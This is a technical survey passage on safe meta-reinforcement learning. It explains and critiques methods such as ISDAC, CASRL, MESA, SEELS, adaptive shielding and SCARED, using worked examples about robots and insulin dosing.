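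The robot can meet the stricter threshold by listening before it enters. If it listens once and hears nothing, the probability that the left corridor is safe rises to 0.988, which is still too low. If it hears nothing a second time, the probability rises to 0.997, and the robot may enter because its belief has changed, even though it is still at the same door.

The starting belief comes from the training distribution, though, so the safety judgment depends on it too. If the engineer had included the dangerous left corridor in 0.5 per cent of the training buildings instead of 5 per cent, a threshold of 0.99 would let the robot go left without listening, even though the real building would be the same. The safety value is a probability under that prior, so leaving rare dangerous tasks out of the simulator makes the agent take more risks.

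The threshold also applies to each action separately. Suppose the robot comes to twenty unrelated corridors, each dangerous with probability 0.05, and could avoid them all. Each time it considers entering one, the safety value is 0.95, because the calculation assumes that the robot will take no further risks. A threshold of 0.9 therefore allows all twenty entries, and the robot gets through without an accident only 36 per cent of the time. To limit the risk over a whole deployment, the agent would have to track the risks it has already taken, which this rule doesn't do.

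### ISDAC, the practical algorithm

ISDAC (Information Safety Dual Actor-Critic), Li and colleagues' practical algorithm, replaces the exact belief with the output of an encoder, which gives the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution over a short vector $\hat z$ that describes the task. Two pairs of networks use samples of this vector. In each pair, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts their value. The task actor and its critic are trained on reward, while the safety actor is trained to choose the action with the highest safety value, as estimated by the safety critic. ISDAC trains two copies of each critic and uses the lower of their estimates, a common protection against overestimation.

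The task actor learns to maximise reward plus $\lambda$ times the safety value. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average safety value of its actions is below $1-\delta$ and falls, at most to zero, when the average is above it. Since this controls only an average over recorded states, the actor can still propose unsafe actions in some of them, and ISDAC checks every proposal before executing it. In deployment the weights stay fixed, and each step goes as follows:

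1. The agent draws a sample $\hat z$ from the encoder's current distribution.
2. The task actor proposes an action for the current state and $\hat z$.
3. If the safety critic's score is below $1-\delta$, the agent takes the safety actor's action instead.
4. The agent adds the result to the context, and the encoder's distribution changes.

The replacement is the safest action that the safety actor can find. It need not reach the threshold itself.

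ISDAC trains the encoder together with both critics, so $\hat z$ should contain whatever helps predict reward and safety. Another loss term keeps the distribution close to a standard Gaussian. The design follows PEARL, introduced in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019). PEARL treats the sampled vector as part of the state, so it can reuse old data to train the policy. Randomness from the encoder's uncertainty makes the agent explore.

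### How much of the theory survives the approximation

The theorems hold for the exact belief, and no result bounds the encoder's error. Bayes' rule determines how confident an agent should be given its observations, but ISDAC's encoder is trained to lower the critics' errors and may be too confident, especially with a short context or an unfamiliar task. A single Gaussian may also fail to represent a belief split between two quite different tasks, since its centre can fall between them.

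A bigger departure is that the agent checks an action against one sample rather than the whole distribution. Suppose the encoder represents the delivery robot's two tasks perfectly. In 95 per cent of draws, the sample indicates task A, in which the left corridor is perfectly safe, so going left scores close to 1 and passes a threshold of 0.99 that should have blocked it. In the remaining draws, the sample indicates task B and the robot may go right, so its risk is higher than if it went left, as with the sampling robot described earlier. This randomness is useful for exploration, but it defeats the purpose of a safety check.

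Averaging the critic's score over many samples would reduce this problem with little extra computation and bring the score of "left" back to 0.95, but the scores would still leave out the value of information. In the Bellman equation, the belief changes from $b$ to $b'$ after each observation, whereas ISDAC's training target for the safety critic uses the same $\hat z$ for the next state as for the current one. If the samples identify the task clearly, the critic scores each situation as if the agent would know the task from then on. If there were no detour, standing at the fork would then get a safety value of 1, because each task has one safe corridor, even though the robot doesn't know which one. The critic would also score listening no higher than waiting.

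These problems are worst in the first steps on a new task, when a safety check matters most, and shrink as the context grows and the samples become more consistent.

### Two tests with a running robot

Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on the half-cheetah in two environments. In the first, the robot has to run either forwards or backwards as fast as it can without exceeding a speed of 6.0. These are the only two tasks, so the test contains no unfamiliar one. In the second, the robot has to match a target velocity between 0 and 3, with a speed limit of 1.5. This environment has 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks. About half of the targets exceed the limit, and on those tasks the robot has to give up reward to stay safe.

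The two comparison methods were PEARL, which does not account for safety, and PEARL-Lagrangian, which adds a critic for expected cost and a multiplier that raises the penalty when the cost is too high. All three methods used the same type of network and the same settings. Li and colleagues counted the unsafe steps per episode and plotted averages over three random seeds.

PEARL earned high returns but greatly exceeded the speed limit. PEARL-Lagrangian had fewer violations, though still well above zero. ISDAC kept violations near zero in both environments with competitive returns. It did about as well as PEARL when the target velocity was below the limit. When the target was above the limit, its returns were lower because it kept violations low.

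These results show that a state-wise safety critic with an override can control the speed of a simulated robot better than a penalty on expected cost. They don't test whether safety should depend on the agent's belief about its task, because the speed limit and the robot's dynamics are the same in every task in both environments. Only the reward changes, so the true safety value is the same under every belief, and a safety critic that ignored the context would be just as accurate. The robot also has little to be unsure about, because its reward depends on the gap between its velocity and the target, and two steps at different speeds are in principle enough to work out the target.

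The comparison also does not show which part of ISDAC produces the gain. PEARL-Lagrangian has no override, so testing ISDAC without its override would show how much the override contributes. Testing the central idea would require tasks that differ in what is dangerous, for example through hidden friction or an unknown load, and a comparison with a safety critic that has no access to $\hat z$. Li and colleagues describe meta-testing as collecting context and then evaluating, but they do not say whether the violation counts include the collecting phase.

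### Planning with an inferred disturbance

An earlier method, CASRL, applies belief-dependent safety to tasks in which the dynamics do vary. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*, consider a robot that feeds medicine to a patient and must not touch him. Patients move their heads differently, so the robot has to work out quickly how the current patient moves. CASRL assumes that the agent already knows which states and actions are safe and is uncertain only about the dynamics.

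CASRL predicts the next state as the sum of two parts. A prior model $h$, which comes from a simulator without disturbances or from the laws of physics, gives a standard prediction. A disturbance model $g$ corrects it using the context $C$ of the current episode:

$$s'=s'_h+s'_g,\qquad s'_h\sim h(\cdot\mid s,a),\qquad s'_g\sim g(\cdot\mid s,a,C)$$

The disturbance model is an attentive neural process, a network that turns any number of observed transitions into a distribution over a hidden vector and predicts from samples of that vector. It adapts within an episode by taking in new data, without changing its weights. The cautious planner CARL, described earlier, has to retrain its networks to adapt.

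Like CARL, CASRL plans by simulating many candidate action sequences, each of them several times. A candidate loses a large penalty $\lambda$ at every step where one of three checks fails:

- the probability of an unsafe state under the full model is at most $\delta$
- the same holds when the prior model predicts alone
- the action itself is within its limits

The penalty is at least the largest possible reward per step times the number of steps, so a single failure outweighs all the reward the plan could collect. CASRL then compares candidates by the average of their worst outcomes, as one version of CARL does.

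The check with the prior model protects the agent while the disturbance model is still poor. Violations are rare, so a model trained on ordinary samples predicts badly in the states where accuracy matters most. To address this, CASRL includes the unsafe transitions from each batch in the set that the model must learn to predict, and fills the rest of the set with safe ones. In the feeding task, this improved predictions in unsafe states without worsening them in safe ones.

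Chen and colleagues tested CASRL on two simulated systems with ten random seeds each. In the first, a cart must swing a pole upright while keeping its angle within a permitted range. The prior model was based only on a 0.6-metre pole, but in the test episodes pole lengths ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 metres, and the masses of the cart and pole also varied. The second system was the feeding robot, with 23 state variables and seven controls. Its prior model was based only on a patient who kept still.

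CASRL had higher returns and fewer violations than a planner whose model adapted with MAML, with the largest difference on the feeding task. PETS, a planner with a probabilistic model but no adaptation, did well at first and then stopped improving. Adding the check with the prior model reduced violations considerably and barely lowered the return. After training, most violations on the cart-pole happened at extreme combinations of length and mass, and most violations on the feeding task happened with patients who moved forward fast.

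The MAML model differs from CASRL in two ways, since it adapts by gradient steps and doesn't estimate its own uncertainty. Chen and colleagues name both as possible reasons for the difference in results. CASRL was not always safe, either. On the feeding task, its violation rate jumped early in training because the robot had to learn to reach the patient before it could touch him.

The experiments set $\delta$ to zero, so a plan passes only if none of its simulated runs is unsafe. A risky plan can still pass by chance. If going left is dangerous with probability 0.05 and the planner simulates each plan 20 times, a plan to go left passes 36 per cent of the time. With ten such plans, at least one passes 99 per cent of the time, and the planner then prefers it. The more candidates the planner tries, the more often it picks one that passed by chance. Using the same simulated tasks for all candidates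 would remove this effect.

### Inferring the task from recorded data

CASRL and ISDAC both have to visit unsafe states to learn about them. Where no good simulator exists, an agent may have only records from a few known tasks, a setting called offline meta-RL. *Cost-aware Offline Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning with Robust In-Distribution Online Task Adaptation* (Guan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) adds a cost constraint to this setting. Its method, COSTA, learns an encoder that takes cost into account when inferring the task. This can be necessary, as with the delivery robot, whose two tasks have identical rewards and differ only in the cost of a corridor. An encoder trained to predict rewards would get no training signal to separate them.

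Records depend on the person or program that made the decisions as well as on the task, and this can mislead an encoder. Suppose one clinic treats mostly insulin-sensitive patients and gives small doses, while another treats resistant patients and gives large ones. An encoder can tell the two groups apart by dose size alone. When the agent later gives a new patient a small first dose, the encoder classifies the patient as sensitive, even though the agent chose the dose itself. *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2022) identifies this problem in earlier methods. It proposes CORRO, which uses contrastive learning to train the encoder so that the representation reflects the task and stays the same when the behaviour changes.

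Guan and colleagues' published code first trains two models for each task. One is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate data like those in the records, and the other predicts cost. The code then trains the context encoder and, last, the meta-policy. The generated data probably show the encoder how the same action would have turned out in another task, a contrast that removes the influence of the clinic's habits.

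A similar problem arises in deployment, when the agent collects its own data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) find in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* that episodes unlike the recorded ones can make the agent's evaluation of a policy unreliable. COSTA therefore gives each trajectory a Safe In-Distribution Score, which measures how well it fits the recorded data in both reward and cost. It collects trajectories with a safe exploration policy and uses the score to filter them before inferring the task.

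The filter cannot prevent harm, because it acts after the agent has run the episode, so safety during adaptation depends on the exploration policy. Filtering may even hide a danger. If a patient reacts to a normal dose in a way that no recorded patient did, the filter may discard that episode because it fits the records badly, even though the agent has the most to learn from it. A safer design would treat a low score as a warning and return to a cautious policy.

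Guan and colleagues report that COSTA consistently balanced safety and reward and outperformed several baselines on simulated robots. Each environment had only three training tasks, except one with two, and a constrained learner (CPO) collected the data in simulation. With so few tasks, an encoder can succeed by identifying which one it has been given, which is much easier than estimating the sensitivity of a patient who falls between those on record.

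### When the task changes midway

Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both assume that the task stays the same throughout an episode. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related limit of context-aware methods such as CASRL, which it counts among the closest to its own approach. These methods generally protect the agent under current or newly encountered conditions, whereas the paper proposes deriving constraints for the conditions the agent expects next.

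Confidence from old evidence can be dangerous if conditions change. CASRL's encoder averages over the transitions in its context and ignores their order. If the patient sits still for 95 steps and then leans forward for five, the movement makes up only a twentieth of the data. Exact Bayesian updating has the same weakness when it assumes the task is fixed. The wheeled robot from earlier slips with probability 0.8 on a wet floor and 0.2 on a dry one. If it starts out considering wet and dry equally likely, drives a hundred steps without a slip and then reaches a spill, it needs a hundred slips before it considers them equally likely again. If its model allowed a 1 per cent chance at every step that a dry floor turns wet, three slips would be enough.

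## Can a separate safety layer be carried over to a new task?

Most of the methods described so far train one policy both to earn reward and to stay safe. Another approach uses an ordinary RL algorithm to learn the task and a separate component to check each proposed action and replace those that look dangerous, much as ISDAC's override does. If the check does not depend on the reward, an engineer can reuse it for a new task. For example, a check that has learned to keep a robot arm from hitting the table can be used both when the arm sorts cups and when it wipes a surface.

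The check still has to adapt when the machine or its surroundings change, since a braking distance learned on a dry floor is too short on a wet one. Three designs meta-learn this adaptation. They all assume that the agent can recognise an unsafe state and is uncertain only about the dynamics, so it has to learn which actions lead to such a state.

### A critic that learns from recorded accidents

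*MESA*, mentioned earlier as a successor to the cautious planner CARL, transfers a safety critic. The critic $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$ estimates the discounted probability that the agent will violate a constraint after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It learns from recorded transitions by moving its estimate towards

$$c_t+\gamma_{\text{risk}}(1-c_t)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

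where $c_t$ is 1 if the current state violates a constraint and 0 otherwise.

The method has three phases. In the first, the critic trains with MAML on records from several environments with different dynamics, taking one gradient step per environment. In the second, the agent receives a small dataset from the new environment and takes 100 or 500 gradient steps on it to adapt the critic and to train a recovery policy solely to choose actions with a low predicted risk.

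In the third phase, the agent learns its task in the new environment and chooses its actions by the rule

$$a_t\sim\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{task}}(\cdot\mid s_t) & \text{if the proposed action has } Q_{\text{risk}}\le\epsilon_{\text{risk}}\\ \pi_{\text{rec}}(\cdot\mid s_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The rule comes from Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan and colleagues published in 2021. The critic and the recovery policy keep learning during this phase. However, when the recovery policy replaces an action proposed by the task policy, the published pseudocode trains the critic on the proposed action paired with the recovery action's outcome. This pairing is probably a misprint. A critic trained this way would learn that blocked actions are harmless, because the recovery policy prevented the accident.

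The discount factor determines how early the recovery policy takes over. In the cart-pole and half-cheetah experiments, $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ was 0.8 and the threshold was 0.1. A collision that is certain to happen in ten steps then has a predicted risk of 0.107, which triggers the switch, but one eleven steps away has a risk of only 0.086. As with ISDAC's safety discount, a vehicle that takes longer to stop would need a larger $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$.

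The tests covered five simulated problems: two navigation courses, a pole on a cart, and a half-cheetah and a four-legged robot that had each lost power in a joint. The most informative baseline is a critic trained on the same pooled records without MAML and then adapted to the same new data. On the navigation courses, MESA had only slightly fewer violations than this critic, probably because changing the dynamics barely changed which behaviour was safe. The difference was much larger on the half-cheetah and the four-legged robot. MESA reduced violations by up to about half, with no loss of task performance.

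Another experiment tested unfamiliar faults. The training records came from half-cheetahs with one completely failed joint, but in the test some joints kept 50 to 95 per cent of their power. MESA again had fewer violations than the pooled critic, and it earned more reward. A weakened joint leaves the robot more control than a failed one, so this result shows transfer to a different kind of fault but not to a worse one.

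The method's weakness is the data it needs in the second phase. A random policy collected this data in the new environment and kept running after violations. For the half-cheetah, the dataset contained 40,000 steps, of which 2,400 were unsafe. A quarter of the data was enough, but performance fell with less. The published violation counts cover only the third phase, so they exclude these unsafe steps.

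For a patient on insulin, the same procedure would require a record of that patient's own episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. *MESA* suggests using accident logs from earlier deployments as data. Such logs may exist for the training environments, but a robot whose joint has just failed has no log of accidents with that fault.

### Planning for every model that fits the data

Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, avoid the need for accidents by transferring a model of the dynamics. They consider a robot that moves unknown payloads for astronauts. It knows where the obstacles are and roughly how it moves, but not how the payload changes its motion. They write the next state as

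$$x_{t+1}=h(x_t,u_t)+g(x_t,u_t)+\epsilon_t$$

where $u_t$ is the control input, $h$ the known part of the dynamics, $g$ the unknown effect of the payload and $\epsilon_t$ a bounded disturbance. They model each component of $g$ as $\theta^\top\phi(x,u)$. A neural network computes the features $\phi$, and its last layer combines them with the weights $\theta$.

Meta-training on many simulated payloads fixes the features and gives a normal prior distribution for $\theta$. In deployment, only the distribution of $\theta$ changes, through Bayesian linear regression:

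$$\Lambda_t=\Lambda_0+\Phi^\top\Phi,\qquad \bar\theta_t=\Lambda_t^{-1}\big(\Phi^\top G+\Lambda_0\bar\theta_0\big)$$

Here $\bar\theta_t$ is the current estimate, and the precision $\Lambda_t$ grows as the agent becomes more certain. The rows of $\Phi$ are the features of the observed steps, and $G$ contains the differences between the observed motion and the motion predicted by $h$.

The agent then has to allow for every value of $\theta$ that remains plausible. These values form a confidence set around the estimate:

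$$\mathcal C_t=\big\{\theta:\ (\theta-\bar\theta_t)^\top\Lambda_t(\theta-\bar\theta_t)\le\beta_t^2\big\}$$

$$\beta_t=\sigma\left(\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\det(\Lambda_t)^{1/2}}{\delta_i\det(\Lambda_0)^{1/2}}}+\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\max}(\Lambda_0)}{\lambda_{\min}(\Lambda_t)}\,\chi^2_d(1-\delta_i)}\right)$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise, $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and $\chi^2_d(p)$ is the $p$-quantile of the chi-squared distribution for $d$ weights. If $\delta$ is the total allowed probability of failure and the state has $n$ components, then $\delta_i=\delta/(2n)$.

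For example, with a single weight, $\sigma=\Lambda_0=1$, six state components and $\delta=0.1$, the set extends 5.7 to either side of the estimate before any data arrive. One observation with a feature value of 3 raises the precision from 1 to 10 and reduces this distance to 1.35. Ten more such observations reduce it to 0.40.

The first theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true weights of all components stay inside their confidence sets throughout deployment. A plan that is safe for all weights in the sets is then safe on the real system, however long the task takes. A limit on the risk of each step would be much weaker, because small risks add up, as they did for the robot with twenty corridors.

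The theorem depends on two properties of the meta-trained model. First, the features must reproduce the true dynamics of every payload exactly, although Lew and colleagues say that a small error would be tolerable with larger sets. Second, the prior must be calibrated, which here means wide enough that, for a payload drawn from the task distribution, the true weights of each component lie in a given region of the prior with probability at least $1-\delta_i$. With the numbers above, that is 99.2 per cent. Lew and colleagues propose checking the model on validation data before deployment. To confirm 99.2 per cent coverage for one component with 95 per cent confidence, an engineer would need about 360 validation payloads with no misses.

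As in Ni and Kamgarpour's theorem, the probability is also taken over the random draw of the task, so the guarantee does not protect a robot whose unusual payload lies outside the sets from the start.

### Exploring until the goal is within reach

The planner also needs a safe place to start, so Lew and colleagues assume a set of states $\mathcal X_0$ and a simple controller that keeps the robot inside it for every payload and disturbance. This assumption plays the same role as a simultaneously feasible policy.

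Their algorithm, SEELS (sequential exploration and exploitation for learning safely), first looks for a plan that reaches the goal. It computes the reachable sets, which contain all states the robot could be in after each step, given the remaining uncertainty. If every reachable set avoids the obstacles and respects the other limits, and the last one lies inside the goal region, the robot executes the plan. Otherwise it plans a detour that is equally safe, ends in $\mathcal X_0$ and collects as much information as possible. The information from one step is

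$$\tfrac12\sum_i\ln\big(1+\phi_i^\top\Lambda_{i,t}^{-1}\phi_i\big)$$

In the one-weight example, the first observation is worth 1.15 and an identical second one only 0.32, so the robot has a reason to try different manoeuvres.

By the second theorem, the robot stays safe throughout exploration and always has another safe exploration plan, again with probability at least $1-\delta$. Another plan is always available because one step of the simple controller counts as a plan. The theorem does not guarantee that the robot reaches the goal. If an obstacle blocks the only route, the robot keeps exploring safely near its starting point.

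Exact reachable sets are too hard to compute for neural-network features. Lew and colleagues therefore draw 1,000 or 2,500 combinations of weights and disturbances, simulate each one, and use the smallest convex region containing the results as an approximation. Samples can miss extreme cases, so the guarantee holds for the implementation only as the number of samples approaches infinity.

They tested SEELS on a simulated free-flying robot with a total mass of 25 to 60 kilograms and a centre of mass up to 7.5 centimetres off centre in each direction. The table gives the percentage of 250 runs in which the robot avoided all obstacles and the percentage in which it also met every other limit and reached the goal.

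| Planner | No collision, low noise | Full success, low noise | No collision, high noise | Full success, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEELS, $\delta=0.1$ | 97.6 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 90.0 |
| SEELS, $\delta=0.5$ | 94.8 | 93.2 | 87.6 | 82.8 |
| Average weights only | 39.6 | 19.6 | 58.8 | 37.2 |
| Generic features, $\delta=0.1$ | 84.0 | 59.6 | 84.0 | 54.4 |

The planner with average weights used the same meta-learned features but ignored uncertainty about the payload, so most of its collisions resulted from overconfidence. The planner with generic features kept the confidence sets but replaced the learned features with random ones. Both the learned features and the confidence sets therefore matter.

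With $\delta=0.1$, SEELS met its target of 90 per cent, but only narrowly at the higher noise level, where it hit an obstacle in about one run in thirteen. A tolerance of 10 per cent is far too loose for a robot working near people. At the lower noise level, the choice of $\delta$ barely affected the success rate. Lew and colleagues suspect that most failures there came from the sampled reachable sets, so $\delta$ alone doesn't determine the real risk.

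They also ran the framework on a real free-flyer, a thruster-driven platform of about 16 kilograms that moves across a table. Its actuators were imperfect, and its mass fell as the gas tanks emptied. They present the results as evidence that the framework is reliable and can run in real time.

A later framework, *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), uses similar plans, which must be safe and end in a safe set for every model that still fits the data. It adds an explicit stopping rule, which ends exploration once the agent's uncertainty is below a chosen tolerance at every state and action it can safely reach.

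### A shield with a measured error margin

Planning a whole route for every plausible model takes a lot of computation. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, usually check only the next step or two. Their predictor is a function encoder, which combines fixed neural networks $g_1,\dots,g_k$ with coefficients that depend on the task:

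$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t)$$

The networks learn in advance from 1,000 recorded episodes. On a new task, the agent uses least squares to fit the coefficients to the transitions it has seen so far. The policy also receives the coefficients as input, so it can adapt without changing its weights.

The method resembles Lew and colleagues' last-layer update, but it doesn't estimate the uncertainty in its coefficients. The shield instead measures uncertainty with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a bound $\Gamma$ on the next one. With 100 past errors and an allowed failure rate of 2 per cent, the bound is the 99th smallest error. This is valid if the errors are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely. A moving robot keeps entering new situations, so Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that adjusts the bound as new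 errors come in.

At each step, the shield works as follows:

1. If the robot is far enough from every hazard, it executes the policy's action without further checks.
2. Otherwise the shield samples several candidate actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead.
3. It scores each candidate by the predicted clearance minus $2L\Gamma$, where $L$ limits how quickly the clearance can change. The factor 2 covers errors in both the robot's position and the obstacles' positions.
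4. It picks at random among the best candidates with a positive score. If there are none, it executes the candidate with the highest score.

If $L=1$ and $\Gamma$ is 4 centimetres, an action predicted to exceed the safe distance by 10 centimetres scores 2 and passes, while one predicted to exceed it by 6 centimetres scores −2 and fails.

If each prediction error stays within $\Gamma$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run proportion of unsafe steps is at most

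$$\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$$

The term $\bar\epsilon$ covers situations where the shield has no safe action to choose. The theorem shows only that it lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the bound allows a violation at every step. If a safe action is always available, the bound is $\delta$, which the experiments set to 2 per cent. That still allows 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. The errors may also cluster. A predictor that is accurate in open space but poor near obstacles can meet the 2 per cent target overall and still fail mostly where the shield matters.

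The agent has even less protection at the start of each episode. The hidden parameters change with every episode, and the agent runs its first 100 steps without the conformal margin while it collects errors for calibration. It also has the least data for estimating the coefficients during these steps. The guarantee is a long-run average, so it does not cover this early period, which matters most for safe exploration.

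To make interventions less frequent, Kwon and colleagues also train the policy with a penalty on actions that lead to high long-term cost. The penalty is zero for policies that never violate a constraint, so it does not change which of them is best.

### How the shield performed on unfamiliar dynamics

Kwon and colleagues tested the method with two simulated robots, a point robot and a car, which had to reach goals, press buttons, push objects and drive in circles. In training, they drew values for gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction between 0.3 and 1.7. In the tests, the values were between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and there were more obstacles.

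Combining the shield with the penalty gave the most consistent balance of return and safety. Constrained policy optimisation and Saute also kept violations low but gave up much of the return. The result is more impressive because all six competing algorithms received the true hidden parameters, whereas the shielded agent had to infer them. However, none of the six used a shield with a fixed predictor, so the main comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from adaptation and how much from simply having a shield.

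The full check ran in 7 to 29 per cent of steps, depending on the task, and episodes took 5 to 45 per cent more computing time. Kwon and colleagues list the lack of tests on physical robots as a limitation.

### How each design fails

The three designs rely on different knowledge and respond differently to a risky proposal.

| Design | Needed in advance | What adapts | Response to a risky proposal |
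|---|---|---|---|
| MESA | Recorded violations, some of them from the new environment | Critic and recovery policy | The recovery policy acts |
| Lew and colleagues | Features that fit every task, a calibrated prior and a safe starting set | Last-layer weights | The planner looks for a safe exploration plan |
| Kwon and colleagues | A known cost function, sensed obstacle positions and recorded motion | Coefficients and error bound | The best-scoring sample replaces it |

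MESA fails when its critic is wrong about unfamiliar states. Unlike a hand-written emergency stop, the recovery policy shares the critic's errors, because it learns by minimising the critic's risk estimate. If the critic wrongly rates a dangerous region as low risk, the agent will not switch to the recovery policy when it heads there, and the recovery policy may even steer towards that region.

Lew and colleagues' planner is more likely to fail by being too cautious. Suppose entering the delivery robot's dangerous corridor leads to a known collision state. A confidence set that covers 99 per cent of buildings has to include task B, so the robot always takes the detour, as it did when the limit applied to every state. Lew and colleagues rejected one standard way of computing reachable sets because it was so conservative that their robots would never have found a safe plan to the goal. Excessive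 caution loses reward but does not cause harm, unless standing still is dangerous.

A shield that predicts only one step ahead can run out of safe actions. The robot from earlier needs a metre and a half to stop on a wet floor. If it moves 10 centimetres per step, the shield does not detect a collision until the robot is almost at the glass door. By then every candidate action leads to a collision, and the best-scoring one is the one that brakes hardest. Predicting further ahead would help, but Kwon and colleagues keep the horizon short because prediction errors build up and the computation takes longer.

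An engineer can prevent this by proving in advance that a safe response always exists. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), a monitor checks each proposed action, and a fallback policy replaces any action the monitor cannot validate. Both depend on bounds for unknown parameters, which the system infers as it runs. Each estimate uses up part of a total allowed probability of failure, typically around one in a million, and the system skips further estimates when too little is left. The system must not use the observed values to decide when to make an estimate, presumably because the agent could then keep only the favourable ones. This approach requires a mathematical model of the system that an expert can reason about, which is often unavailable for the robots that need learning most.

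### From robots to patients

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this line of research by adding a shield to agents that adapt through their context alone. It cites violations on unseen simulated diabetes patients as evidence that a policy can meet its constraints in training but break them in deployment.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng study diabetes treatment in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent observes glucose readings, the insulin and carbohydrates still active in the body, and the meal schedule. It chooses insulin doses and recommends meals. They train it on one simulated patient from each cohort and test it on nine others. A shield checks the agent's actions using a glucose predictor that adapts to each patient, and the policy needs no retraining.

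Insulin dosing is harder to shield than driving around obstacles. Insulin keeps working for hours, so a one-step prediction captures little of a dose's effect, and an injection is irreversible. But the agent can recommend a meal, which raises glucose, so the shield may still have a safe action after an excessive dose.

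## Can a policy with fixed weights adapt safely from its history alone?

The methods covered so far usually adapt to a new task by changing the policy's weights, an explicit belief or a safety layer's estimate of the dynamics. An in-context agent adapts only by reading its growing history. This makes it convenient to deploy, because the machine only has to run the network, without gradients or learning rates. The history includes the cost of every step, so the network can in principle learn from it what is dangerous, at least on tasks that resemble those in training. In simulation, such agents can keep average costs low on tasks they have not seen, but nobody has proved that they stay within a cost budget on those tasks.

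### A budget for every episode

Moeini and colleagues, who describe their work as the first study of safety in this setting, consider an agent that runs $K$ episodes on one unseen task with fixed weights $\theta$. It should solve

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}G(\tau_k)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[G_c(\tau_k)\big]\le\delta\;\text{ for every }k$$

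where $G(\tau_k)$ is the total reward of episode $k$, $G_c(\tau_k)$ its total cost and $\delta$ the budget. The constraint applies to each episode separately, so a cheap tenth episode cannot make up for an expensive first one. This is safe exploration in the sense used throughout.

The first episode is the hardest because the agent has no history yet. Like every other adapting agent, it must start with behaviour that is safe on all tasks. In the benchmarks described below, it can stay near its starting point or run slowly with little or no penalty.

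### One multiplier for all episodes

Their method, SCARED (Safe Contextual Adaptive Reinforcement via Exact-penalty Dual), uses a transformer that takes the history and the remaining budget as inputs. The remaining budget starts each episode at $\delta$ and falls by the cost of each step. If $\delta$ is 5 and the agent has hit two obstacles at a cost of 1 each, the remaining budget is 3. Training draws a new budget for each history, so one network learns to act under many budgets, and an operator can change the budget later without retraining.

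The network's input includes the limit on how much cost it may incur, but training must also teach it to stay within that limit. The standard method gives each constraint its own Lagrange multiplier, a weight that turns cost into a penalty. With one constraint per episode, a history of $K$ episodes needs $K$ multipliers. The designer must therefore fix $K$ before training, and if some training histories are shorter than $K$ episodes, the multipliers for late episodes receive fewer updates than the others. Moeini and colleagues found that this made training less stable.

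Sharing one multiplier among all episodes causes a different problem. Suppose the budget is 2 and the expected costs of three episodes are 3, 1 and 0. Relative to the budget, these are +1, −1 and −2, which add up to −2. A penalty on the sum would ignore the violation in the first episode. It would also charge the agent for each unit of cost in the other two, where it still has budget to spend. SCARED therefore counts only the excesses:

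$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}G(\tau_k)\Big]-\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[g_k(\pi)\big]_+,\qquad g_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[G_c(\tau_k)\big]-\delta$$

Here $[x]_+$ is the larger of $x$ and zero. In the example the penalty is $\lambda$, and all of it comes from the first episode. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and updating the multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

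$$\lambda\leftarrow\big[\lambda+\eta\max_k g_k(\pi)\big]_+$$

The multiplier rises as long as any episode is over the budget.

A penalty of this kind is exact, meaning that a large enough finite $\lambda$ keeps the best policy within the budget. Suppose the delivery robot knows that the left corridor is dangerous and can choose only between that corridor and the detour. Compared with always taking the detour, going left with probability $\alpha$ adds $8\alpha$ to the reward and $10\alpha$ to the cost, or 0.8 units of reward per unit of cost. With $\lambda=0.5$, the reward gained by exceeding the budget of 1 outweighs the penalty, so the robot always goes left. With any $\lambda$ above 0.8, its best choice is $\alpha=0.1$, which uses the whole budget. An ordinary penalty on all cost would stop the robot from going left at all when $\lambda$ is above 0.8.

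### A theorem about training tasks

A fixed point is a pair of a policy and a multiplier $\lambda$ that the two updates leave unchanged. Under the main theorem's assumptions, the policy in every fixed point is feasible and optimal. Conversely, every optimal policy forms a fixed point with any $\lambda$ at least as large as the largest of the $K$ separate multipliers. In principle, a single multiplier can therefore replace the $K$ separate ones without sacrificing feasibility or optimality.

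The theorem does not show that training reaches a fixed point, and Moeini and colleagues leave a full convergence proof to others. It assumes that each policy update finds the exact optimum, which gradient training of a transformer does not do. It also assumes that optimal multipliers exist. The usual guarantee for that is Slater's condition, which fails when the budget is zero, and the budgets in some of the tests start at zero.

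For safe adaptation, the biggest gap is between training and deployment. The updates require the policy's cost on a task, which is available only for the training tasks. The theorem therefore describes the goal of training on those tasks. It doesn't address generalisation, meaning whether the same network stays within the budget on a new task.

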